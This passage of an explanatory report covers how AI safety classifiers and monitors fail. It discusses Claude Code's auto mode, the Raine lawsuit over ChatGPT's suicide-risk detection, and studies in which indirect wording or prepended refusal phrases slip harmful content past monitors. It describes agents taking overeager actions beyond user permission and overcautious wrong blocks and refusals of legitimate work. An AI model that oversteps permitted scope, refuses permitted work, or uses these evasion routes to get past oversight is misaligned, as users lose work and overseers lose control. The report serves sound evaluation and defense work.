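The miss rates for overeager actions are much less certain than the rates of wrong blocks because they come from only 52 actions. The 17% miss rate is about nine missed actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. The estimate that the second stage released 11% of correct flags depends on only five or six actions.

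The sample of 52 actions also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed, because it includes only actions that an employee refused or that were flagged afterward. Anthropic used the same sample to tune the first stage, so that stage may perform worse on new cases.

### Rules that keep commands from the classifier

Because permission rules are applied before the classifier, a rule that was convenient under manual approval can let actions bypass the classifier. Suppose the programmer had grown tired of approving Python scripts and written a rule that allowed all of them. In auto mode, even a script that deleted a customer database would run without the classifier checking it, although the rule and the classifier would both be working as designed.

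Anthropic anticipated this problem, so Claude Code suspends broad permission rules when a user enters auto mode and restores them when the user leaves. These are rules that allow any shell command, any program in a general-purpose language such as Python, or any script that a package manager can run. Narrow rules, such as one for a particular test command, stay in effect.

Such broad rules were common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for general-purpose languages that amounted to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules, so between about a quarter and half of users had a rule that would have kept many risky commands from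 the classifier. Users had written these rules because they were tired of approval prompts, and the rules would also have weakened the classifier that replaced those prompts.

Anthropic acknowledges that any list of rules to suspend will be incomplete. Until version 2.1.236, for example, auto mode kept rules for Monitor, a tool that also runs shell commands, so a broad Monitor rule could approve those commands without review. A narrow rule can also allow a use that its author didn't foresee. Users who want more protection can turn on a setting that suspends every rule allowing shell commands, but each command then has to wait for the classifier.

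Companies can make a similar mistake when they customize the classifier's own rules. Suppose an administrator wants to add a ban on changes to the payroll system. If the new list of block rules doesn't include a marker that stands for the built-in ones, it replaces them all, including those on production releases and on overwriting shared history. The classifier would then be more lenient, even though the administrator meant to make it stricter. Anthropic provides a command that shows the rules in effect, but someone has to think to run it.

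The exemption for edits inside the project leaves a larger gap. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on deliberately vague maintenance tasks, and 36.8% of the 253 actions that changed something skipped the classifier because of this exemption. Partly as a result, auto mode missed far more than 17% of the actions that exceeded the user's permission. Ordinary programming involves fewer such tasks, so the two miss rates don't conflict. But the exemption relies on the programmer being able to review an edit before it does harm, which isn't possible for every file in a project.

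### Work that Claude hands to a subagent

A check can also lose information it needs when an agent delegates work. The main agent gives a subagent its task, and the classifier monitoring the subagent receives that task where the user's message would normally be.

In the checkout example, the main agent might interpret "clean up old branches" as deleting every shared branch older than a month, and start a subagent to do it. The subagent's instructions would explicitly call for the deletion, so a classifier given only those instructions would treat it as authorized by the programmer, even though the programmer never mentioned shared branches or a one-month cutoff.

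Claude Code checks a subagent's task before the subagent starts, while it can still compare the task with the programmer's original request. The subagent's actions then go through the same rules and classifier as the main agent's. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews what it did before the main agent receives the report. If this review finds a problem, Claude Code adds a warning to the report but still delivers it.

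These checks cover the handoffs that OpenAI's developer kit leaves to developers, but they give delegated work more chances to be wrongly blocked, because harmless work has to pass the check on the task as well as the checks on each action. Anthropic hasn't published separate error rates for the handoffs.

### Wrong blocks over a long session

The chance of at least one wrong block grows with the number of actions checked, by the same formula as it grows with the number of layers that can each block a request. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and its errors are independent, a session with 100 checked actions has a 33% chance of at least one wrong block. If auto mode used only the first stage, which wrongly blocks 8.5%, that chance would be more than 99.9%, and auto mode would be nearly useless for long tasks.

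*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an analysis by a team at the payroll company Gusto, which found that auto mode denied at least one action in roughly 10% of sessions since mid-May. That is well below 33%, but the two figures measure different things, because Gusto counted every denial, including correct ones. Gusto's sessions may also have been short. At a wrong-block rate of 0.4%, 26 checked actions per session would be enough to give 10% of sessions a wrong block. The 0.4% rate also comes from Anthropic's employees, whose work and settings may differ from Gusto's.

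The classifier denied actions in 10% of sessions at Gusto, which Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode does useful work without slowing legitimate tasks. But the rate would be the same whether the denials prevented harm or blocked legitimate work, so someone would have to read a sample of them to test that claim. One Gusto engineer did say that the blocks he encountered made sense.

Wrong blocks are also unlikely to be independent. By default, the classifier treats a company's own cloud storage as external until someone lists it as trusted, so it may block every upload in one session and nothing in the next. Errors would then affect fewer sessions than the formula predicts, but those sessions would be much more frustrating.

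Auto mode reduces the damage from wrong blocks by letting Claude continue after a denial. Claude receives the reason for the denial and an instruction to find a safer approach and not to evade the restriction. If the classifier blocks Claude from deleting shared branches, Claude can delete the branches on the programmer's computer and ask about the shared ones. Anthropic says a wrong block therefore usually requires only one retry. In the malware-reminder cases, by contrast, subagents gave up and returned an unedited file.

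Retrying with a safer approach may take longer or leave part of the job undone. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If errors were independent, three harmless actions in a row would all be blocked only about once in 16 million sets of three, so such a run almost certainly has a common cause. Anthropic says the usual cause is missing information about the systems at the user's company.

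In March, Claude Code ended a run if it reached the limit when nobody was available to answer. It now skips the blocked action and keeps working, which saves the rest of the job but may leave the user with an incomplete result.

### Auto mode compared with manual approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team subscriptions from August 14, 2026, and later extended this to other subscriptions. By then, users were approving 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, which suggests that people judge a whole plan more critically than one command in a long series.

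To support the change, Anthropic published a study of 1,053 paid testers who did coding work in a specially built environment. Partway through each session, the vendor running the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

The testers also became less careful over time. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's catch rate didn't change with session length. Adding a tester's approval to auto mode would have helped very little, since the testers caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode let through.

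This is good evidence that people who approve a long series of prompts miss obvious dangers, but weaker evidence about programmers working on their own projects. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas Anthropic's 52 real cases often depended on what the user had meant. The study measured only misses, so a fair comparison would also need the rate at which the testers and auto mode stopped harmless commands.

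Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The comparison is only suggestive, because a model graded the harm and the difference could partly reflect who chose auto mode, what work they used it for, or why the systems flagged sessions in each mode.

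A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off, so for many users the realistic alternative to auto mode was no review. Auto mode is clearly safer than that. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems, and it conceded in its March post that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who checks every action carefully.

### Requests that leave the limits unstated

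Later tests suggest that many errors begin with the request. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran Claude Code and two competing agents on the vague maintenance tasks that Ji and colleagues had written. One task asked the agent to delete old experiment files without saying whose. Under the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files.

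Claude Code's classifier blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the permitted scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within it (37%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. But across the three agents, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor the tool output. No classifier could have reliably inferred those limits, though a careful colleague might have asked about them.

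The researchers then stated the limits in each request and had the classifier judge the same actions again. Misses fell from 16 of 24 to two, and wrong blocks fell from 42% to 2%. When Claude Code repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, it proposed no forbidden actions, so there were none for the classifier to catch.

These results are a best case, because the researchers took the limits from the answer key. Real users may state their limits incompletely or incorrectly. The results also vary between runs. In three runs with the original requests, the classifier missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions.

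Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the classifier's usual model, Claude Sonnet 5, with the more capable Opus 5.5. Misses fell from ten of 24 to one, but Opus 5.5 had refused all 197 requests to carry out the second-stage review. Claude Code treats a refusal as a block, so the deliberately oversensitive first stage in effect made the final decision. Wrong blocks rose from 23 to 134 on 224 permitted actions from a different set of tasks.

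Anthropic's documentation describes a similar conflict in the released product. A separate safety check sometimes refuses the classifier's own request, and Claude Code then blocks the action without showing the usual notification or listing it among the actions the user can approve. These blocks also don't count toward the limits, three in a row or 20 in a session, that trigger the return to manual approval.

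## How ChatGPT's detection of suicide risk connects to its replies

A classifier in a chat product can correctly label a message as a sign of suicide risk without affecting the model's reply if the model never receives the label. In Claude Code's auto mode, by contrast, an action that the classifier blocks doesn't run. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025, allege that OpenAI's systems detected his distress but never acted on it.

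Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on August 26, 2025. Their claims include wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

### What the Raine family alleges

In their *First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI's moderation tools scored every message and picture in Adam's conversations for self-harm, among other subjects. They count 377 messages flagged for self-harm, with the weekly number rising from two or three in December 2024 to more than 20 by April. They also allege that OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses requests for copyrighted text.

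ChatGPT's refusals to reproduce copyrighted books show that OpenAI can make it decline requests. But ending a conversation can do more harm than refusing to reproduce a book, because it may leave someone in distress with nobody to talk to.

Of the 377 flagged messages, 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. If OpenAI had set its threshold for intervening at 50% rather than 90%, it would have intervened about eight times as often with Adam, but also more often by mistake with other users. The Raines also describe a clear miss, in which a picture Adam uploaded on the day he died scored 0% for self-harm risk, although months of earlier messages would have made its meaning plain.

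The Raines say OpenAI's systems recorded these scores at the time, but they don't explain in that passage how they obtained them. If someone instead ran the messages through the classifier afterward, the scores would show only what OpenAI could have detected.

The argument also concerns the rules for ChatGPT's behavior. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required the model to refuse content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. For mental health topics, the first Model Spec, in May 2024, instead instructed the model to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI left self-harm off its list of disallowed content and covered it in a section on taking extra care, though the model still had to avoid encouraging or enabling it. The Raines allege that the rules also required ChatGPT to "assume best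 intentions" and barred it from asking users to clarify what they meant.

The Raines call the result an unresolvable contradiction, which is too strong for some of these rules, since a crisis counselor can stay in a conversation and still withhold dangerous information. Reading each request charitably is harder to reconcile with a duty to prevent imminent harm, because preventing harm sometimes requires suspicion. The Raines allege that ChatGPT assumed good intentions anew with every message, whatever Adam had written before.

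The older rule also had a drawback, because if ChatGPT applied it to any mention of suicide, as the Raines believe it did, a person who confided suicidal thoughts would have received a flat refusal. A published rule shows how OpenAI wanted the model to behave, but it can't establish why ChatGPT gave a particular reply.

### OpenAI's answer and the state of the case

OpenAI answered in court on November 25, 2025. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the company called Adam's death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. According to OpenAI, Adam told ChatGPT that he had been having suicidal thoughts for several years before he started using it, and ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

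OpenAI also argued that Adam had tried to get around the guardrails, and that the harm resulted partly from his failure to heed warnings and other people's failure to respond to his distress. In the news report *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, objected that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms by using ChatGPT the way the company had programmed it to act.

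In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI argues that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and later reported that the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

The Raines' count of 377 flags and OpenAI's count of 100 referrals could both be accurate, because a model can recommend a crisis line in one reply and give a harmful answer in a later one. Neither total shows whether detection affected the replies. That would require matching each flag with the reply that followed it.

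In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined the case with 11 other California cases. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. The order paused the cases until a trial judge took over. By December 1, the group had grown to 33 lawsuits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service, which would shield the company from product liability law. No court appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT's design contributed to Adam's death.

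State governments have made similar allegations. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on October 14, accusing the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe. Florida had sued in June. These suits are also at an early stage.

### What OpenAI acknowledged about its safeguards

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a statement describing several layers of safeguards. Since early 2023, the company had trained its models to withhold self-harm instructions and respond with empathy. The models refer people who express suicidal intent to professional help, which in the United States is the 988 suicide and crisis hotline. Classifiers block replies that go against this training, with stronger protections for minors and for people who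 aren't logged in. ChatGPT also suggests a break during very long sessions.

OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations, because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade." ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, after many more messages, give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers had let through replies they should have blocked, usually because a classifier had underestimated their severity.

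OpenAI admitted to these weaknesses in ChatGPT in general but did not say that either one affected Adam's conversations. The Raines argue that the company knew about the first one and concealed it, while OpenAI said only that it had learned of the problem over time.

The two weaknesses are worse together. The classifier is meant to catch bad replies when the model's training fails, which is most likely late in a long conversation. By then, a reply may seem mild without the earlier messages, so a classifier that scores it alone could easily score it too low.

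The Raines also cite test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o, the model Adam used, had a success rate of 100% on single questions about self-harm instructions, but 73.5% on conversations with several turns. The first score alone gave no sign of a problem. The multi-turn test may have used harder material as well as longer conversations, so length may not account for the whole difference.

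Long conversations would be riskier even if the effect of the model's training never weakened, because the risk adds up over many replies, as the risk of a wrong block does over a long session in auto mode. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 replies would pass 99.9% of single-question tests, but over 300 replies it would have a 26% chance of giving at least one, if its errors were independent. The chance would be higher if the training's effect weakened during the conversation.

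### Four ways to use a flag

Suppose a classifier flags both a nursing student who asks ChatGPT to quiz her on the warning signs of suicide and a teenager who, after weeks of conversation, writes that he can't picture next year. The developer has to decide how the product responds to a flag.

The developer can just log the flag. The student then gets her quiz without interruption, and the company can study the flags later to improve its training. But the log doesn't help the teenager, or anyone else the system correctly flags, unless another layer responds.

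A second option is to show the model the flag. The model has the whole conversation, so it can recognize that the student is studying and give the teenager a more careful reply. But this relies on the same model whose training may have weakened during a long exchange. A mistaken warning can also make the model's replies stiff or reluctant, much as the malware reminder affected Claude Code, and the student might get hotline numbers after every question.

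The product can also send the conversation to another model that handles such subjects better, which avoids relying on one that has already begun to give bad answers. The student may get a slower reply or one in an unfamiliar tone, a minor drawback if the second model is good. The teenager benefits only if the classifier flags him and the second model receives enough of the earlier conversation to understand his message.

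Finally, a person can review the flag. Only a person can phone a parent or visit someone, and for the teenager that may matter more than any reply. Mistakes also do more harm at this stage. A stranger may read the student's private messages, or an unnecessary alert may frighten a family or expose something a teenager had good reason to keep from his parents. If users expect this, those who most need help may stop confiding in ChatGPT, which would leave the classifier unable to detect their risk.

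The number of users makes human review especially difficult. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of weekly users have chats with signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*. If that share still held in February 2026, when ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, about 1.35 million people a week would have such chats. A classifier that flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people correctly and 9 million by mistake. Checking everyone flagged, at five minutes each, would take more than 20,000 full-time reviewers.

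In August 2025, OpenAI sent conversations in which users planned to harm others to a small team that could ban accounts and, if the threat was imminent, contact the police. The company did not refer self-harm cases to the police, citing users' privacy. Even a very accurate classifier would therefore not have brought the police to someone at risk of suicide.

### Changes since the lawsuit

OpenAI has since made its detection trigger more kinds of response. In early September 2025, it announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it would introduce parental controls within a month and route sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. By late October, it was moving sensitive conversations from other models to ones it considered safer. Anthropic's fallback, by contrast, sends flagged requests to a less capable model.

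Routing changes which model answers, but it still depends on detection. If the system underestimates the severity of a message, the same model keeps answering. OpenAI said in August that it was adjusting its classifiers' thresholds, which should reduce such misses but increase mistaken flags.

Switching models without notice can also confuse users. Someone who chose a model for its manner and is writing about a parent's death may suddenly get a reply in a different tone and think they said something wrong. A visible notice would explain the change, but a distressed person would also learn from it that software had marked the message as a concern. The wording of the notice therefore matters, and so does how many ordinary messages about grief or illness trigger it.

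Parents who use ChatGPT's parental controls receive safety notifications about their teenagers' use of it, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). In the same February update, OpenAI said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact who could also receive alerts. Choosing the contact in advance gives adults some control over who learns of a crisis. But both features work only for people who have set them up, and the parents of a teenager in trouble may well not have done so.

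*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter guardrails and parental controls, in August 2026. In response to the states' lawsuits, the company said that no system can be perfect and that its age-specific protections lead the industry.

OpenAI now also uses safety summaries, short notes meant to carry important context from earlier exchanges into later ones. They address the Raines' complaint that ChatGPT judged each message on its own. A teenager who expressed suicidal thoughts on Monday should get a more careful answer on Thursday, even to a question that looks harmless.

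### The results OpenAI has published

The results are encouraging, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. When the company made GPT-5 the default model in August 2025, it reported that poor responses in mental health emergencies were more than 25% less common than with GPT-4o. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published that October, reported that a further update, made with help from more than 170 mental health experts, reduced the rate of responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard by 65 to 80%. At that rate, between 20 and 35 of every 100 such responses would remain.

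OpenAI reports that, with safety summaries, safe responses on GPT-5.5 Instant improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. If that is a relative gain, about 30% of replies would still be unsafe if the starting rate of safe responses was 50%, but only about 3% if it was 70%.

OpenAI also had the summaries graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Accuracy matters because an error in a summary can affect later conversations. If a summary records the nursing student's practice questions as her own feelings, she may get cautious replies for as long as ChatGPT keeps using it.

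OpenAI did check for that kind of harm and found that users in everyday chats had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is useful evidence about wrong blocks, which safety tests often leave out. But it doesn't settle whether the same is true for nurses, novelists or bereaved people, who account for a small share of everyday chats and are the most likely to be flagged by mistake. OpenAI's image generator had shown the same pattern, wrongly refusing few realistic prompts but many difficult ones.

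One of the newer lawsuits concerns conversations that took place after most of these changes. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services when he expressed suicidal thoughts, The San Francisco Focal reported. No court has tested that account either. A perfect score on OpenAI's published measures would not resolve the family's complaint, because those measures grade ChatGPT's replies and the family also objects that nobody outside the conversation was told.

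## Safety monitors that flag what the model already refuses

A classifier can flag nearly every harmful request in a test and still add little protection, because the model may have refused most of those requests anyway. Suppose a model refuses 90 of 100 harmful requests and answers ten, and a classifier in front of it flags 95 of the 100. The classifier scores 95% whether the model would have refused all five requests it misses, in which case no harmful answers get through, or answered all five, in which case five do.

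Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven classifiers used as safety monitors and found that all of them performed worse on requests the model answers than on requests it refuses.

### Scoring monitors on answered requests

Karne took 647 harmful requests from three public test sets and prepared indirect, direct and blunt versions of each, all asking for the same thing. Karne then sent every version eight times to Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, and counted a request as answered if at least one of the eight replies gave the harmful help.

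Gemma answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded directly and 340 when they were worded indirectly.

Four of the monitors read only the text of the request. Two are probes, which read Gemma's internal state, just as the first stage of Anthropic's newer weapons classifiers reads Claude's. The seventh, Latent Guard, compares Gemma's internal state with its typical states for harmful and harmless prompts. For a fair comparison, Karne set each monitor to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from real chats. The table gives the results for the indirect versions. Its last column covers the 344 requests that Gemma refused in their blunt version but answered in a softer one.

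| Monitor | Refused requests flagged | Answered requests flagged | Ratio | Missed, of 344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 63% | 55% | 1.1 | 153 |
| WildGuard | 63% | 47% | 1.4 | 177 |
| Qwen3Guard | 55% | 26% | 2.1 | 245 |
| Attention probe | 71% | 22% | 3.2 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 66% | 24% | 2.8 | 261 |
| Linear probe | 67% | 21% | 3.2 | 270 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26% | 4% | 6.4 | 321 |

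Every monitor flagged requests the model refused more often than requests it answered, by a factor of 1.1 to 6.4. The lowest ratio was for gpt-oss-safeguard on indirect wording, and its margin of error reaches 1.0, so there may have been no real gap in that case. There was a gap on direct wording, where gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 78% of refused requests and 39% of answered ones.

An ordinary test would not have shown most of this. Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt requests, or roughly 610, which looks excellent, but Gemma would have answered only six of the requests it flagged.

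Gemma's answers suggest that the requests it answered were not simply milder ones that it and the monitors were right to let through. For 297 of the 344 requests, two automatic graders agreed that at least one of Gemma's answers was harmful, and two people who checked a sample of 200 answers rated nearly all of them harmful. The gap also appeared within every category of harm, from fraud to violence, when Karne pooled results from the four text monitors. A second model, Qwen3-32B, answered even more of the indirect requests, and the best text monitor missed 195 of the 470 requests whose refusal depended on wording.

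Catching a request the model would refuse anyway can be useful, so Karne goes a little too far in arguing that it adds nothing. If Gemma answers a request once in 20 tries, it has a 66% chance of refusing eight times in a row, so some requests counted as refused would eventually get an answer. A flag can also help a company find an account that keeps making harmful requests. But if the aim is to stop harmful answers, the requests the model answers are the right ones to score a monitor on.

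### Plain wording as a sign of harm

The monitors and the model made similar mistakes because both treated explicit wording as evidence of harm. When a request became less explicit but kept the same purpose, Gemma was more likely to answer it and the monitors were less likely to flag it.

Karne found the same pattern by measuring how closely Gemma's internal state resembled its usual state for harmful prompts, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. Refused requests averaged 3.1 in the indirect version and 4.9 in the blunt one, while answered requests averaged between 1.2 and 1.5 in every version. Latent Guard flags anything above 2.1 on this scale, which is between the two groups' averages. Monitors that use the model's own representation of harm repeat the model's errors.

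The text monitors don't have access to Gemma's internal state, but at least one has a similar weakness. Karne computed the average difference between Qwen3Guard's internal states for indirect and blunt requests, then added it to the monitor's internal states as it read indirect requests that Gemma answers. The share it flagged rose from 26% to 100%, with no change to the text. A random adjustment of the same size had almost no effect. An adjustment computed only from harmless prompts raised the share to 96%, which suggests that the monitor was responding largely to bluntness itself. This is one experiment on one monitor, but it fits the other results well.

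### How seven monitors missed more than one

Karne also tested stacks of monitors on the 344 requests whose refusal depended on wording. The best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 153 of them. A stack of all seven monitors, in which any one could flag a request, missed 184.

Adding monitors can't increase misses if their settings stay the same. But Karne held the stack to the same limit as a single monitor, so all seven together could flag only 1% of harmless prompts. The monitors mostly raised false alarms on different prompts, so two monitors that each flagged 1% of harmless prompts flagged between 1.5% and 1.9% as a pair. Each monitor in a stack therefore has to be less sensitive to keep the stack within the limit.

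*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) gives the general rule. If any of k classifiers can raise an alarm and the total rate of false alarms must not exceed α, a developer can set each classifier to a rate of

α / k,

which is safe however much the false alarms overlap. If the false alarms are independent, the developer can use the slightly higher rate

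1 − (1 − α)^(1/k).

If seven monitors share a 1% limit on false alarms, both formulas give each monitor a limit of about 0.14%. That limit can be somewhat higher if their false alarms overlap, but each monitor is still far less sensitive than it would be alone, so misses rise steeply.

| Misses, of 344, when the monitor flags this share of harmless prompts | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
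| gpt-oss-safeguard | 323 | 238 | 162 | 112 |
| WildGuard | 298 | 221 | 177 | 133 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 338 | 330 | 321 | 309 |

(The verdicts of gpt-oss-safeguard vary between runs. It missed 162 in this test and 153 when Karne took the majority of three runs.)

With a wrong-block allowance of 0.1%, each of the seven monitors missed at least 298 requests. Combining them recovered much of the lost sensitivity, but they still did worse than gpt-oss-safeguard alone with the full 1% allowance. Llama Guard 3 was an especially poor addition because it used part of the allowance and caught very little.

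Pairs of monitors did only slightly better. With each monitor at its own 1% setting, the best pair missed 108 requests but wrongly flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. At the same 1.8% rate, gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116. When Karne held the pair to 1% in total, it missed 163, compared with the single monitor's 153. If the two monitors' misses had been independent, the pair would have missed a predicted 149, barely better than the single monitor, so the limit on wrong blocks accounts for most of the disappointing result.

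Karne made all the monitors in a stack equally sensitive. A developer could instead give most of the allowance to the best monitor, or average the monitors' scores so that a high suspicion score from one can outweigh a low one from another. Averaging reduced the misses to 133 for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, but this was the only one of 21 pairs in which averaging beat the best single monitor.

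### Retraining a monitor to ignore wording

Karne had more success with retraining than with stacking. Karne trained versions of Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests, along with harmless prompts, and tested them on the other 197. After each round, Karne reset the monitor to flag 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, so false alarms increased mainly on less ordinary text, such as the safe but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest.

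| Training examples | Answered requests flagged | Indirect harmless prompts flagged | Safe XSTest questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original monitor) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
| The same, plus harmless requests with alarming words | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

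Training the monitor on all three wordings of each harmful request nearly eliminated the misses. But indirect wording appeared only in the harmful training examples, so the monitor learned to associate it with harm and flagged 16% of harmless prompts that used it. Adding harmless prompts in the same three wordings fixed this and reduced detection only modestly.

The wrong flags on XSTest were harder to remove. Karne added 1,350 safe prompts to the training data from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse. This reduced the XSTest errors only from 9.4% to 8.3%, and it cut average detection on 24 other sets of harmful requests from 55% back to the original monitor's 44%. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect and close to dangerous subjects, so the monitor apparently learned to treat that style as safe.

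The final version worked better. Its extra harmless examples used alarming words at all three levels of directness, and Karne penalized the monitor for changing its original scores on harmless text. This version still flagged about 12 of the 250 XSTest questions, compared with one for the original monitor. When Karne repeated the procedure on Llama Guard 3, the rate rose from 1.6% to 13.3%.

The rate on ordinary prompts stayed close to 1%, so these errors would mostly affect people whose innocent requests sound alarming, as with OpenAI's image generator.

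### Refusal phrases that make a harmful reply look safe

Output classifiers can also learn a misleading shortcut, which is to treat the language of refusal as proof that a reply is safe. This can work well in training because developers often train classifiers on replies to harmful requests, taking the harmless replies from models with refusal training, which usually decline, and the harmful ones from models without it.

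In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) checked two sets of training data for safety monitors. WildGuardMix, the training data for the monitor WildGuard, contains 21,286 replies to harmful prompts. Of these, 10,651 are refusals, all labeled harmless. In the other set, only 114 of 19,750 refusals are labeled harmful.

The researchers then added a standard refusal sentence to the start of 282 harmful replies, leaving the harmful content unchanged. They tested three such sentences on nine classifiers and counted the replies for which at least one sentence changed the verdict from "harmful" to "harmless". The rate ranged from about 5% to 38% across classifiers, compared with 0.7% to 5.7% for three neutral sentences. WildGuard had the highest rate. It had caught 67% of the original replies, so the refusal sentences reversed more than half of its correct verdicts.

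Training data seems to explain much of the difference between the classifiers. Two of the nine were trained on a set with 5,200 added safe replies, which were more varied and included some that explained a danger or offered other help. Refusal sentences affected these two hardly more than neutral sentences did. Other differences between the classifiers may also have contributed, since Feng and colleagues didn't train otherwise identical classifiers on different data.

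This makes the output classifier less independent of the model's refusal training than it appears. If that training only partly works, the model may apologize but then give the harmful answer anyway. The classifier is supposed to catch such replies, but the apology makes it more likely to let them through. Feng and colleagues inserted the apologies themselves, so their results don't show how often models produce these mixed replies in normal use. The 114 examples in the second training set suggest that they are uncommon but do occur.

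The same bias can distort safety tests. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) examined 11 language models as judges of which content was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could skew their preferences by up to 98%. A developer who relies on such a judge could mistake a more apologetic product for a safer one.

Feng and colleagues also developed a repair that doesn't require retraining the whole classifier. They identified the internal components most responsible for the shortcut, up to 8.6% of the total, and switched them off. Across seven classifiers, the average rate of reversed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The classifiers still recognized genuine refusals nearly as well as before.

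Their overall accuracy score also hardly changed, but that score combines misses and wrong blocks, so an improvement in one can hide a decline in the other. The larger version of Llama Guard 3 went from catching 62% of harmful replies to catching 77%. The published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged more harmless replies, rising from about 37 to about 90 of 1,406. Some of the improvement therefore came from flagging more replies in general.

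### Counting outcomes by layer

A product's total refusal rate doesn't show which of its layers causes the refusals or which blocks are necessary. The Jev experiment shows both, because it recorded how each request ended. In the experiment, Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI, scored each request for harm before a small open model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, could answer. *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) describes Jev as returning decisions with probabilities instead of writing text.

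The researchers saved the small model's reply to every prompt in advance, so it is possible to tell how the model would have answered each blocked request without the filter.

| Outcome with the filter in place | Harmful prompts | Safe XSTest questions |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked, model would have answered | 510 | 24 |
| Filter blocked, model would have refused | 188 | 0 |
| Filter allowed, model refused | 5 | 3 |
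| Filter allowed, model answered | 17 | 223 |
| Total | 720 | 250 |

Together, the model and the filter refused 27 of the 250 safe questions, or 10.8%. The filter alone caused 24 of those refusals, all on questions the model would have answered. A developer who saw only the total might blame the model and try to reduce its refusals, which could have fixed at most three cases.

The filter blocked 698 harmful prompts, but the model would have refused 188 of them (27%) anyway. It would have answered the other 510, but that count somewhat overstates the filter's benefit because *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* counts any reply without a refusal as an answer. One of the researchers read 40 of the model's answers to harmful prompts and found that only 34 were harmful. At that rate, the filter prevented about 430 harmful replies.

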